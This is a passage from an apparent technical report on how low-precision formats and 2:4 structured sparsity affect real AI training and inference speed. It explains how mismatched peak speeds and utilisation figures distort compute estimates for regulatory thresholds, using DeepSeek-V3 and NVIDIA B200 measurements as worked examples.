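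Part of the fall in utilisation comes from dividing by a single peak speed. NVIDIA kept the last four blocks of the network in BF16 for the NVFP4 run. Llama 3 8B, one of the models it trained, has 32 blocks, so about an eighth of the operations in the blocks could not run at the 4-bit rate. The highest possible speed for that mixture is about 6,500 trillion operations per second, which would put utilisation at 28%, still barely half the BF16 figure.

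Both speed-ups are consistent with 49% of the BF16 run's time going on work that speeds up in line with the peak, and the other 51% staying the same. With that split, doubling the peak would make training 1.32 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make training 1.58 times as fast. Even infinitely fast multipliers would not quite double the speed of training. The close match is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run also differed from the others in its BF16 layers and in how much data each chip processed at once.

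### What takes up the rest of the time

Developers usually leave steps such as attention and normalisation in 16 or 32 bits, and these steps account for some of the time that low precision doesn't reduce. In the BERT measurements, the steps outside matrix multiplication took 39% of the time.

Low precision also adds work, because the chip has to compute the scales and round every number before a block-scaled multiplication. The H100 has no hardware for fine-grained scales, so software has to apply them inside the multiplication loop. The website glennklockwood cites an NVIDIA estimate that DeepSeek's method, which depends on such scales, trained only 38% faster than BF16 would have, although the chips' peak FP8 rate is double their peak BF16 rate. Blackwell chips apply MX scales in hardware. In NVIDIA's B200 runs, MXFP8, which uses finer scales, was less than 1% slower than FP8 with one scale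 per array.

Even so, the B200 figures are lower than NVIDIA had led people to expect. glennklockwood reports that a presentation at the company's 2025 conference pointed to a gain of 50% to 60% from MXFP8 on Blackwell, compared with 32% here. The two results may come from different models and settings, which clearly affect the gain.

In memory, NVIDIA kept the gradients in BF16 and the master weights and the optimiser's running averages in FP32, whatever format it used for the multiplications. Updating the weights therefore moved about as many bits in an NVFP4 run as in a BF16 run. NVIDIA's memory table also lists FP8 weights as "FP8x2", apparently two 8-bit copies of each weight, which would take as much space as one 16-bit copy. Chips that train a model together also have to exchange gradients, which faster multipliers do not speed up.

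When low precision saves memory, it can increase speed by more than the faster arithmetic alone would. The 4-bit format let NVIDIA process four sequences at once on each chip instead of two. Larger batches keep the multipliers busier, so some of the 1.59× speedup came from saving memory rather than from 4-bit multiplication.

Google's early TPUs show the effect of memory almost in isolation, because their matrix units multiplied in BF16 even when the program stored its numbers in FP32. Wang and Kanwar report that when Google changed its reference models to store more of their numbers in BF16, the models ran between 4% and 47% faster, with a geometric mean of 13.9%, even though the multiplications were in the same format as before.

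### Tests on finished models

Independent tests of finished models show even less benefit from low-precision formats. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) benchmarks text generation on B200 and B300 servers. With a 70-billion-parameter model on the B200, FP8 was 34% to 36% faster than FP16 but slightly slower than BF16. FP16 and BF16 have the same peak speed on this chip and ran equally fast on a single GPU. On eight GPUs, BF16 was 38% faster than FP16, which the paper attributes to less efficient software for FP16. Someone who tested only FP8 and FP16 would have credited low precision with a gain that better 16-bit software also provided.

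With an 8-billion-parameter model, the B200 was fastest in BF16, at 23,000 to 24,000 tokens per second. One of the B200 systems reached only 19,000 in FP8, so a format with twice the peak throughput can be slower in practice. These results do not contradict NVIDIA's training figures, because they come from text generation, which depends more on memory and software than training does.

There are fewer controlled comparisons on other makers' chips. AMD's simulated MXFP4 training, for example, could not measure speed.

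The savings come closest to the square law in long matrix multiplications. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) measures FP32 multiplication on NVIDIA's GB200, both on the chip's ordinary FP32 units and by emulation with three BF16 pieces per number. The emulated version does nine times as many multiplications, but it finished in less than half the time and was about 40% more power-efficient for large matrices. Each BF16 operation must therefore have used about 8% of the energy of an FP32 one. The figure would be 50% if energy scaled with bit length, 25% if it scaled with bit operations, and 11% if it scaled with the square of the mantissa length. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings from BF16, because the BF16 work ran on tensor cores and the FP32 work did not.

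### Choosing a weight for each cost

The measurements make more sense if we split the cost of an operation into three parts:

cost = a × m² + b × n + c

Here m is the number of mantissa digits and n the number of bits. The first term covers multiplication, the second covers moving the inputs, and c covers everything that does not depend on the input format, such as the running total and the work between multiplications. The constants a, b and c depend on the chip, the program and whether we are measuring area, energy or time, so no single weight can be right in every case.

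| Cost | 8-bit weight | 4-bit weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a floating-point multiplier | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Bits moved or stored, without scales | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Training time on NVIDIA's B200s | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Weighting operations by bit length fits memory and data movement, and also peak speed on chips that double their rate each time the bit length halves. Weighting by the square of the mantissa length fits the multiplier, which mostly concerns chip designers. Calculating what a run cost in money requires the measured time, since a cloud company charges the same for an hour of 4-bit or 16-bit work. At NVIDIA's measured speeds, 10^24 operations take about 238,000 B200-hours in BF16, 180,000 in MXFP8 and 150,000 in NVFP4. Scaling the BF16 figure by bit length would give 119,000 for MXFP8 and 60,000 for NVFP4, so a 4-bit training budget based on it would cover less than half the hours needed.

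Electricity use is harder to estimate, because chip time does not determine it. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* finds that the B300 draws close to its limit of 1,100 watts on some tasks and barely a third of that on another. McLellan (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence...and Artificial Performance*, a post for the chip-design company Cadence, recommends rating chips by operations per watt and per square millimetre, because a raw count depends so much on what counts as an operation. For a training run, the equivalent is to meter the electricity, which measures energy directly without assigning a weight to each format.

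## What structured sparsity delivers in practice

A chip's sparse peak applies only to matrices that fit the 2:4 pattern, and few models have such matrices without pruning. The gain therefore depends on how well the model works after pruning as well as on the chip's speed.

### Pruning and retraining in 2021

NVIDIA originally presented evidence that networks could lose half their weights and remain just as accurate. Mishra and colleagues tested their method of pruning and retraining on more than 50 combinations of network and task, mostly involving images.

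| Network and task | Measure | Dense | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification | Accuracy, % | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, object detection | Average precision | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| GNMT, translation | BLEU | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| BERT-Large, question answering | F1 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| SqueezeNet v1.0, image classification | Accuracy, % | 58.09 | 54.08 |
| SRGAN, image enlargement | FID (lower is better) | 14.65 | 16.60 |

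Small networks such as SqueezeNet lost 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy at first. They recovered it when Mishra and colleagues reordered the columns of the weight matrices before pruning, which spread the large weights more evenly across the groups of four. SqueezeNet's accuracy was then 58.38 percent.

The comparison favours sparsity somewhat, because the sparse networks were trained twice and the dense ones apparently once. The second round is also expensive. With BERT, repeating only the short final stage of training did not restore accuracy, so Mishra and colleagues had to repeat the pretraining. A developer of a large language model would have to pay for a second pretraining run.

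### Single matrix multiplications

Mishra and colleagues found that 8-bit multiplications on the A100 approached double speed only when the matrices were large. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's sparse and dense software on newer chips too. The table gives the speed-up from 2:4 sparsity for square matrices, by side length. A value below 1 means the sparse version was slower.

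| Chip and format | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, INT8 | 1.18 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
| A100, FP16 | 1.24 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| H100, FP8 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| B200, FP8 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 1.85 |
| B200, FP4 | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Two papers from Meta report similar gains. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou et al., 2025) reports 1.5 to 1.7 times the dense FP8 speed on the H100. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza et al., 2026) reports a speedup of up to 1.5 times for matrices with sides of 4,096 and 16,384.

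The measured speed-up from sparsity also depends on how good the dense software is. On the B200, Shao and colleagues measured a sixfold speed-up in INT8, which is more than 2:4 sparsity can deliver by skipping half the multiplications. They attribute the result to poor dense INT8 software. For the largest matrices, dense multiplication took more than three times as long in INT8 as in FP8, while sparse multiplication took about 1.6 milliseconds in either format.

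The FP4 slowdown is doubtful for a different reason. The dense time for the largest matrices is probably wrong, because it implies about 12,900 trillion operations per second, and the B200's dense peak is roughly 9,000 trillion.

The speeds below show how far the chips were from their sparse peaks. They are calculated from the times for the largest matrices and given in trillions of operations per second. The sparse speeds include the skipped operations, as the sparse peaks do.

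| Chip and format | Dense speed | Sparse speed | Sparse peak | Share of sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, INT8 | 350 | 764 | 1,248 | 61% |
| H100, FP8 | 687 | 1,189 | 3,958 | 30% |
| B200, FP8 | 2,903 | 5,371 | 9,000 | 60% |

The H100's sparse speed was below its dense peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The percentage is correct only if the chip was the SXM version. Slower versions have lower peaks, so the same speed would be a higher percentage of peak.

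### Pruned language models

Most work on large language models avoids a second full training run, and the accuracy results vary widely. Shao and colleagues report that pruning Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, to the 2:4 pattern cut its average score on reasoning tests from 54.0% to 15.3%. They say in one place that they fine-tuned the pruned model and in another that they only removed the smallest weights from a finished one, which would make such a large drop much less surprising. They were also promoting an alternative to 2:4.

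Larger models have done better. *2:4 Sparse Llama* (2024), a post by the software company Neural Magic, reports that a pruned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept 98% of the original's score on a set of general benchmarks. In a comparison on the blog of the machine learning library PyTorch, Llama 3 8B fell from 70.7 to 66.8 when 2:4 sparsity was combined with 4-bit weights. Some of that loss comes from rounding the weights to 4 bits. A dense version with 2-bit weights, which the blog lists at the same compression ratio, scored 66.4, so pruning half of the 4-bit weights lowered the score about as much as cutting them all to 2 bits.

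Structured sparsity speeds up whole models less than it speeds up single matrix multiplications. Neural Magic reports up to 30% higher throughput from sparsity alone in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. NVIDIA measured a 33% gain with a pruned Llama 2 70B on H100s in MLPerf Inference, a public benchmark for running AI models. The pruned model met the benchmark's strict 99.9% accuracy target without retraining, although it gave shorter answers.

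Part of NVIDIA's gain came from using less memory. The pruned model was 37% smaller, so it fit on one H100 and no longer had to be split across chips that exchanged data. Skipping multiplications therefore contributed less than 33%.

Gains are larger when a model processes long prompts, because the chip works on many tokens at once and the matrices are large. Results from Shao and colleagues imply that 2:4 sparsity made Qwen2.5 7B process long prompts about 1.7 times as fast on an A100 in INT8. Text generation gains less, because memory often limits its speed.

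Shao and colleagues' alternative prunes only two weights in every eight. Their program rearranges the remaining six into three overlapping groups of four, each with at most two non-zero values, so the chip can process them as ordinary 2:4 groups. The chip performs six multiplications instead of eight, which limits the speed-up to about 1.33 times if the hardware processes 2:4 groups at exactly double speed. Qwen2.5 7B reached that limit on the A100, and Qwen3 kept a score of 51.6%. For models pruned this way, the sparse peak overstates the best possible speed by 50%.

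### Training with sparse weights

Training is harder to speed up because the weights keep changing, and so does the choice of which two to prune in each group. Suppose a group is 5, −3, 2.9 and 1. Pruning gives 5, −3, 0 and 0. If the third weight then grows to 3.1, the pruned group jumps to 5, 0, 3.1 and 0, and such jumps disrupt training.

Madhyastha and colleagues avoid them with soft thresholding, which moves every weight towards zero by the second-smallest magnitude in its group. In the same example, the group goes from 2.1, −0.1, 0 and 0 to 2, 0, 0.1 and 0, so a small change in the weights has only a small effect. The chip has to repeat the thresholding as training proceeds, but Madhyastha and colleagues found that this took negligible time.

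The backward pass multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, so the zeros must fit the pattern along both rows and columns. *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* (2021) divides the matrix into 4 × 4 blocks, tries every pattern that fits in both directions, and chooses the one whose remaining weights have the largest total magnitude. Of the 1,296 ways to keep two values in each row of a block, only 90 also keep two in each column. With so few patterns to choose from, the method often has to discard larger weights.

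Larger groups allow more choice in which weights to keep. *TSENOR* (2025) presents a fast way to find sparsity patterns that hold for both a weight matrix and its transpose, and reports that keeping 16 of every 32 weights harms accuracy much less than using smaller groups does. But NVIDIA's sparse tensor cores support only the 2:4 pattern, and *TSENOR* leaves a practical training speed-up to future work.

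Madhyastha and colleagues tested sparse weights in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. Keeping both weight matrices in these blocks sparse throughout training raised the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model from 2.758 to 2.844, or about 3%. That increase is roughly twice the gap NVIDIA found for 4-bit training, although the models differ.

They estimate that 2:4 sparsity in these blocks would make training a 405-billion-parameter model 1.2 times as fast. They calculated this from a 1.5-fold speed-up in the multiplications and the blocks' share of the work, and did not time a training run. If half the steps had to be dense to restore quality, training would be about 1.09 times as fast.

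### Sparse activations

Activations can contain many zeros without any pruning. Haziza and colleagues used squared ReLU, an activation function that turns negative values into zero and squares the rest. During training of a 7-billion-parameter model, 84% to 98% of its outputs became zero. The chip can then skip half the multiplications, and the result stays exact for any group of four values with at most two non-zeros. Making the other groups fit this pattern removed about 1% of the non-zero values.

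The backward pass was again the main difficulty, because it sums over tokens and a feature that is usually zero may be active for ten tokens in a row. Haziza and colleagues shuffled the tokens to break up these runs, and kept the 5% of features with the fewest zeros in ordinary dense form. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 63 billion tokens then reached a perplexity of 2.652, compared with 2.651 for the dense version. Without the shuffling, perplexity was 2.919.

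Sparse activations caused almost no loss of quality at the scale Haziza and colleagues tested, but the speed gain is modest. They simulated the sparsity in the training run and timed the feed-forward block separately. Sparsity made the block up to 1.3 times as fast. If the block took half the training time, the whole run would be at most about 1.13 times as fast.

Madhyastha and colleagues combined 2:4 sparsity in the weights with a sparser pattern in the activations. This pattern divides the matrix into blocks, keeps only four columns in each and applies 2:4 sparsity to those columns. A router chooses which features to keep for each token, much as in a mixture-of-experts model. The method made the multiplications 6 to 7 times as fast but needed dense training steps at the end to recover the lost quality.

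| Model | Sparse steps | Dense steps | Loss, dense baseline | Loss, sparse method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30,000 | 30,000 | 2.758 | 2.755 | 1.35 |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 38,000 | 1.863 | 1.866 | 1.39 |

Average benchmark scores also matched those of the dense models. But the speed-up reported for the larger model cannot be right. Even if the 10,000 sparse steps took no time, the 38,000 dense steps would limit the speed-up to 1.26 times. If a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, as the paper estimates, the speed-up would be about 1.13 times.

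Training ends with dense steps, so the finished model has no 2:4 sparse weights to speed up inference either. The models are also small. The largest has 7 billion parameters, whereas NVIDIA has trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits.

### Serving software and benchmark submissions

Support for 2:4 models grew for a while. In June 2024, *Add support for Marlin 2:4 sparsity* (danieldk, 2024) added this support to Hugging Face's software for running language models. That December, Red Hat (2024) announced routines for vLLM that combined 2:4 sparsity with FP8 on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100.

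Some of that support has since gone. LLM Compressor is a tool that prepares models for vLLM, and its guide *int4 Weight Quantization of a 2:4 Sparse Model* warns that vLLM no longer runs models in the main format for 4-bit weights with 2:4 sparsity. A proposed change to LLM Compressor's code would remove its 2:4 compression altogether as an unsupported feature. NVIDIA's own libraries still include sparse multiplication, so a company with good engineers can build its own support, as Shao and colleagues did for vLLM.

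NVIDIA entered its 2:4 version of Llama 2 70B in MLPerf's open division, where companies may change the model. The closed division compares systems on the same model and doesn't allow pruning, so the lack of 2:4 entries there is weak evidence about demand. The open division provides better evidence. In its next round, NVIDIA instead removed whole layers and parts of layers from Llama 2 70B, and AMD entered a model in 2025 that it had also pruned by removing whole layers.

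AMD claims that removing 21% of the layers of Llama 3.1 405B raised throughput by 82%. Doing 21% less work would explain a gain of only about 27%, so other changes presumably contributed most of it. The remaining matrices are dense and run on any chip, so the dense peak is still the right one to use.

Low precision has spread much further than structured sparsity. AIwire (2025) reports that median scores for Llama 2 70B doubled in a year, partly because more systems supported FP4. Companies can use FP4 in the closed division if the model still meets the accuracy target.

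### The sparse peak as a measure of capacity

A buyer who uses the sparse peak assumes that every multiplication runs on a suitably pruned matrix at double speed. Only large multiplications measured in isolation come close to that. On whole models, Neural Magic and NVIDIA measured gains of about 30%, less than a third of the 100% gain in the sparse peak, and the estimates for training with 2:4 sparsity are lower still.

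For a group of chips, the gain from sparsity also depends on how much of the work uses it. Suppose 5% of a data centre's work ran on 2:4 models at 1.33 times the dense speed. Its capacity would be about 1.3% higher than without sparsity, but adding up the chips' sparse peaks would make it look 100% higher. The dense peak is much closer to the real figure, and it would still be closer if all the work ran on pruned models at that speed.

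The strongest argument for using the sparse peak is that an export official might reasonably want to know the most a determined buyer could achieve, instead of what most buyers do. But even the 1.7-fold gain for prompts on the A100, which comes from an unusually favourable task, is less than the twofold gain implied by the sparse peak.

The sparse peak would be a better measure if leading developers released large 2:4 models that matched dense ones, and if common serving software ran those models at nearly twice the speed. Better methods for sparse training could make this possible, but they would have to work on models with far more than 7 billion parameters, and their speed-ups would have to be measured over complete runs.

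Chips could also remove the need for pruning, as NVIDIA claims Rubin does for most models. If independent tests confirm both the speed and the accuracy, Rubin's sparse peak could be a fair measure of its capacity for inference.

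## Precision errors in estimates of training compute

Analysts use peak speeds to estimate the compute used in a training run. If they combine the peak speed for one number format with a utilisation calculated for another, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two. Using the peak speed for sparse operations can double the error again.

### Counting from the design or from the hardware

The two formulas given earlier need different information. The architecture formula needs the number of active parameters, P, and of training tokens, D:

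C ≈ 6 × P × D

The hardware formula needs the number of chips, N, the time in seconds, L, the peak rate, H, and the utilisation, U:

C = N × L × H × U

Only H and U depend on the number format.

The architecture formula leaves out some of the operations in attention, and their number grows with the length of the text. This omission rarely makes much difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on sequences of 131,000. Erben and colleagues find that the formula's total for this model, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is about 6% lower than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

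Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilisation, according to *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation fills gaps in its database of models. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators because it works for any training method and lets developers keep the model's design and data secret. The two recommendations suit different users, since a regulator can demand utilisation records but an outside analyst usually has to guess. Most format errors come from guesses about utilisation.

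### Matching the peak and the utilisation

Multiplying a utilisation by the peak it was measured against gives the rate the chip achieved. An analyst could use any peak on the data sheet, even one for a format the developer never used, and still get the right total if the utilisation is measured against that same peak. Using a peak twice as high halves the utilisation, so their product stays the same.

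An estimate of training compute will be wrong if its utilisation figure comes from runs that used a different number format. Utilisation is generally lower in formats with fewer bits. On NVIDIA's B200, for example, it fell from 52% in BF16 to 21% in NVFP4. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. The examples in its original guide range from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for one of Google's systems, and all predate large-scale training in 8 bits.

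Developers often report model FLOP utilisation, which Erben and colleagues define as the number of tokens processed per second divided by the maximum the hardware could process. That maximum depends on the number format, so the percentage is hard to use unless the developer says which peak it used. Developers also calculate utilisation from the model's design, so multiplying it by the matching peak and the chip time gives roughly the same total as the architecture formula. If the two totals agree, the peak and the utilisation match, but this is not independent evidence that the total is right.

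### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek has published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to use both formulas. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the architecture formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or about 10 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the total operations by this time gives an average of 327 trillion operations per second per chip. The rate during the main stage of training was slightly higher, because the GPU-hours include later stages whose tokens are not counted in the 14.8 trillion.

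The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speeds as the H100. The table shows what share of each peak the run achieved, and what the hardware formula would give at a commonly assumed utilisation of 40%.

| Peak used | Trillion operations per second | Share achieved | Estimate at 40% | Estimate divided by 3.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 33% | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 17% | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.4 |
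| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 8% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.8 |

The estimate in the last row is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, although the run used only about a third of that amount. An analyst would get this estimate by copying the 8-bit speed from NVIDIA's H100 data sheet and missing the footnote that the speed assumes structured sparsity, which DeepSeek did not use.

The most accurate estimate in the table wrongly assumes that DeepSeek trained in BF16, and it is 21% too high. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, but using the FP8 peak makes the total 2.4 times too high. This is because the customary 40% utilization comes from older runs and suits BF16 better than FP8.

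The FP8 format explains only part of the 2.4-fold error. According to the NVIDIA estimate mentioned earlier, DeepSeek's FP8 method trained 38% faster than BF16 would have. If that is right, the same run in BF16 would have achieved about 24% of the 16-bit peak, so assuming 40% would have made even a BF16 estimate 1.67 times too high. Utilization may have been this low because mixture-of-experts models spend a lot of time exchanging data and the H800 has slower connections than the H100. The remaining factor of 1.45 arises because the peak doubles in FP8 but the speed rises by only 38%.

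### Guessing the format

Analysts often don't know which number format a model was trained in. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identifies the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models released from 2008 to 2025. A program searched technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and passed the surrounding text to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to classify. This method made 8 mistakes on a test set of 194 hand-labelled models.

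The gaps are probably worst for the largest recent runs. Epoch AI could not determine the number format of many well-known models from recent years because their developers published few details. It also found that early users of a new format tended to be among the developers with the most compute. The runs that matter most to regulators are therefore the most likely to use a new format and the hardest to check.

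Epoch AI also put models labelled "FP16" and "FP16 / Mixed" in the same category, so even a correct label does not show what share of operations used each format.

When a paper does not name the format, Epoch AI advised in its original guide to consider who trained the model and when. For large models from companies, it recommended assuming FP16 or BF16, because companies have engineers to optimise expensive runs. Students rarely optimised theirs (one PhD student told Epoch AI, "I press the train button and wait"), so for their models it suggested assuming the default format of their software.

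Epoch AI's examples include OpenAI's Image GPT, a model that generates images. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of training on V100 chips but did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a large company had trained the model in 2020, and used the tensor-core peak of 125 trillion operations per second. To suit that peak, it made a judgement to set utilisation at 30%, the low end of its usual range, because tensor cores reach full speed only with suitable matrix sizes. The resulting estimate was 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

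For DeepSeek-V3, the same guide's 16-bit assumption and default utilization of 30% for large language models would give 3.0 × 10^24 operations, within 10% of the architecture formula's result. The agreement is partly luck, because the guide was written before 8-bit training was common and so its rule for companies avoids the doubled 8-bit peak.

Guessing the number format can cause larger errors with older chips. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training for a week on one V100 but didn't report the precision or whether they used tensor cores. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. If the type of chip is also unknown, Epoch AI's original guide gives average peak performance by year. For 2018 to 2021, the 16-bit averages are about 6 to 12 times the 32-bit ones, so the choice of format can affect the estimate more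 than the number of chips.

Epoch AI can tolerate such errors because it studies trends across many orders of magnitude. It labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. A twofold error in an estimate due to number format is within even the narrowest of these ranges.

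Epoch AI makes some of its estimates without hardware data. It fits curves relating benchmark scores to training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably used. This method doesn't require knowing the number format. If the known models were trained in BF16, the result is roughly the amount of BF16 compute that would have given the same scores, rather than a count of the operations performed. This is a crude form of learning-based discount. Better data or a better model design would also raise the estimate, so the method cannot isolate the effect of precision.

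### The 30% margin

The European Commission allows a much smaller error than a factor of three. Developers may choose any method, as long as they judge their total to be within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer reports 10 × 10^24 operations, the true total should be between 7 × 10^24 and 13 × 10^24.

Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it treats overstatement and understatement differently:

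| Reported total | True total, if reported total = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Four times too high | 0.25 | 75% |
| Twice too high | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half the true total | 2 | 100% |
| A quarter of the true total | 4 | 300% |

All four are outside the margin. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimate that uses the 8-bit peak and 40% utilisation has an error of 59%. The opposite mistake, multiplying the 16-bit peak by the 17% utilisation that the run achieved against the 8-bit peak, would give about 1.6 × 10^24, half the actual total.

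An error in the assumed utilisation can use up the margin even if the analyst has the number format right. If the analyst assumes 40% and the true figure is between 30% and 50%, the error is at most 25% of the estimate. It can reach 50% if the true figure is anywhere in the wider range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give.

Doubling or halving the peak by mistake matters little for a run far from a threshold, but it can put a run near one on the wrong side. Erben and colleagues argue that even an overestimate that turned a run of 2 × 10^25 operations into one of 4 × 10^25 would make little difference, because thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. Near the EU's threshold of 10^25, however, a run of 6 × 10^24 operations would appear to cross it if its developer doubled the peak, and a run of 1.8 × 10^25 would appear to fall below it if its developer halved the peak.

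In one of its examples, the European Commission estimates the compute for an unnamed image generator with 1 billion parameters from 200,000 hours on A100 chips, assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. The result is 1.08 × 10^23, just above the criterion of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. The assumed peak fits 16-bit training. At the dense TF32 peak of 156 trillion, the same hours and utilisation would give 5.6 × 10^22, which is below the criterion.

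The format therefore determines whether this model meets the criterion. The Commission used this model and seven others to justify the criterion. It estimated the training compute of six of the eight from their architecture, so a format error could have affected only the other two estimates.

### Comparing two estimates

Erben and colleagues want developers to calculate the total with both formulas, partly because a large gap could reveal a mistake. They compared the two for 23 models in Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

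This spread is wider than other comparisons suggest. In an earlier check of a few models, Epoch AI found that estimates differed by a factor of no more than 1.7, and Erben and colleagues cite a factor of two as the maximum. But the ratios in their own comparison have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68. If each ratio divides the larger estimate by the smaller, some of the estimates must have differed by more than a factor of two.

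This spread is too wide for the comparison to catch format errors reliably. The 2.4-fold gap for DeepSeek-V3 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Confusing 16-bit and 8-bit peaks, or dense and sparse ones, would produce a much smaller gap.

For smaller gaps, the main text recommends averaging the two totals with the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. For DeepSeek-V3, with the mismatched estimate of 7.9 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 5.1 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 4.6 × 10^24. If the architecture formula is right, the errors are 36% and 29%, so only the harmonic mean is within the Commission's margin.

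Averaging makes sense if both estimates have random errors of similar size. A mismatched peak is a mistake with a known cause, so it would be better to find it than to halve its effect by averaging. Checking against electricity use, as Erben and colleagues also suggest, would not reveal the mistake. The regulator could use electricity data to estimate roughly how many hours the chips ran, but would still need a peak and a utilisation to convert hours into operations.

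### Assuming the smallest format

Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format as a cautious baseline in a narrow case, when several models using different formats share a chip and utilisation records cannot separate them. For example, one model may train in FP16 while another generates text in FP8. They acknowledge that this assumption may overstate the total, but accept this because the aim is to identify risky models.

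Suppose H100s run for 1,000 chip-hours, spend half the time training one model in 16-bit and half running another in 8-bit, and reach 40% of the matching peak in both. The training takes about 7.1 × 10^20 operations. Applying the 8-bit peak to all the hours, at the same 40%, gives 2.8 × 10^21, four times as much. Using the wrong format's peak doubles the estimate, and counting the other model's work as training doubles it again.

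For a single mixed-precision run, they advise considering only the matrix multiplications and using the format of each training phase. This works when all the multiplications in a phase use the same format. But DeepSeek kept attention in BF16, and NVIDIA combined 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications in Nemotron 3 Super. An analyst might be tempted to apply the smallest-format rule to such runs too.

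DeepSeek-V3 shows the problem with the rule of using the peak throughput of the smallest number format, which in its case is FP8. The FP8 peak gives the right total compute with the matching utilisation of 17%, but 2.4 times that total with a utilisation of 40%. The rule is therefore safe only for someone who already has a matching utilisation and so doesn't need the rule.

NVIDIA's measured training speeds on the B200 show the same problem with 4-bit arithmetic. The table shows how far off an estimate would be if it assumed 40% utilisation, where 1 means the estimate is exact.

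| Actual format | Measured speed, trillion operations per second | Using the peak for the actual format | Using the 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Assuming the smallest format at 40% utilisation would have overstated the training compute of every one of these runs, by a factor of three for BF16. Knowing the right format helps in the first two cases but not in the third, because 40% is nearly twice the utilisation NVIDIA reached in 4 bits.

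When one run mixes formats, the analyst can average the peaks, but the method depends on what the shares measure. The simple average of 1,583 trillion operations per second in the earlier H100 example is right because the chips spent 60% of their time on 8-bit operations and 40% on 16-bit ones. If these were shares of the operations instead, the 16-bit ones would occupy 57% of the time, because they take twice as long at peak speed. The correct peak would then be:

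1 / (0.6/1,979 + 0.4/989) ≈ 1,413 trillion operations per second

In that case the simple average is 12% too high. That is within the Commission's margin, but it leaves less room for other errors.

### Converting a utilisation

An analyst who has a utilisation for 16-bit training can convert it for use with another format's peak:

new utilisation = 16-bit utilisation × speed-up × 16-bit peak / new peak

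The speed-up here means how much faster the whole run is in the new format. On the B200, NVIDIA measured speed-ups of about 1.3 for 8-bit training and 1.6 for 4-bit. A utilisation of 40% in BF16 would therefore correspond to about 27% in FP8 and 16% in NVFP4.

With these figures, not knowing the format matters much less. DeepSeek's chip-hours would give 4.0 × 10^24 operations for a 16-bit run and 5.3 × 10^24 for an 8-bit one, instead of 4.0 and 7.9 × 10^24. Both totals are still too high because 40% utilisation was too high for this run, but the format now changes the total by only a third. For a B200 run that could have used 16, 8 or 4 bits, a figure midway between the highest and lowest estimates would be at most about 26% off, as long as the 16-bit utilisation was right and the speed-ups applied to that run.

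Few analysts can replace the assumed 40% utilisation with a measured figure. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of the causes of compute growth. It also tried several software tools that count operations, and found that they worked for the forward pass but usually gave wrong results once it added the backward pass.

### Steps for an estimator

1. Use 6 × P × D if the active parameters and training tokens are public. Add the missing attention operations if much of the training used very long texts.
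2. Otherwise, find the chip-hours for each stage of the final run and the exact version of the chip.
3. Identify the format of the matrix multiplications in each stage. If there are several, combine their peaks according to the time spent on each.
4. Use the dense peak for that format. Don't obtain it by halving the sparse peak unless the maker confirms that the ratio is two.
5. Use a utilisation measured against the same peak, or convert one from another format. If the format is unknown, calculate the total for each plausible format and report the range.
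6. Divide the total by the chip time and compare the result with speeds that developers have measured.

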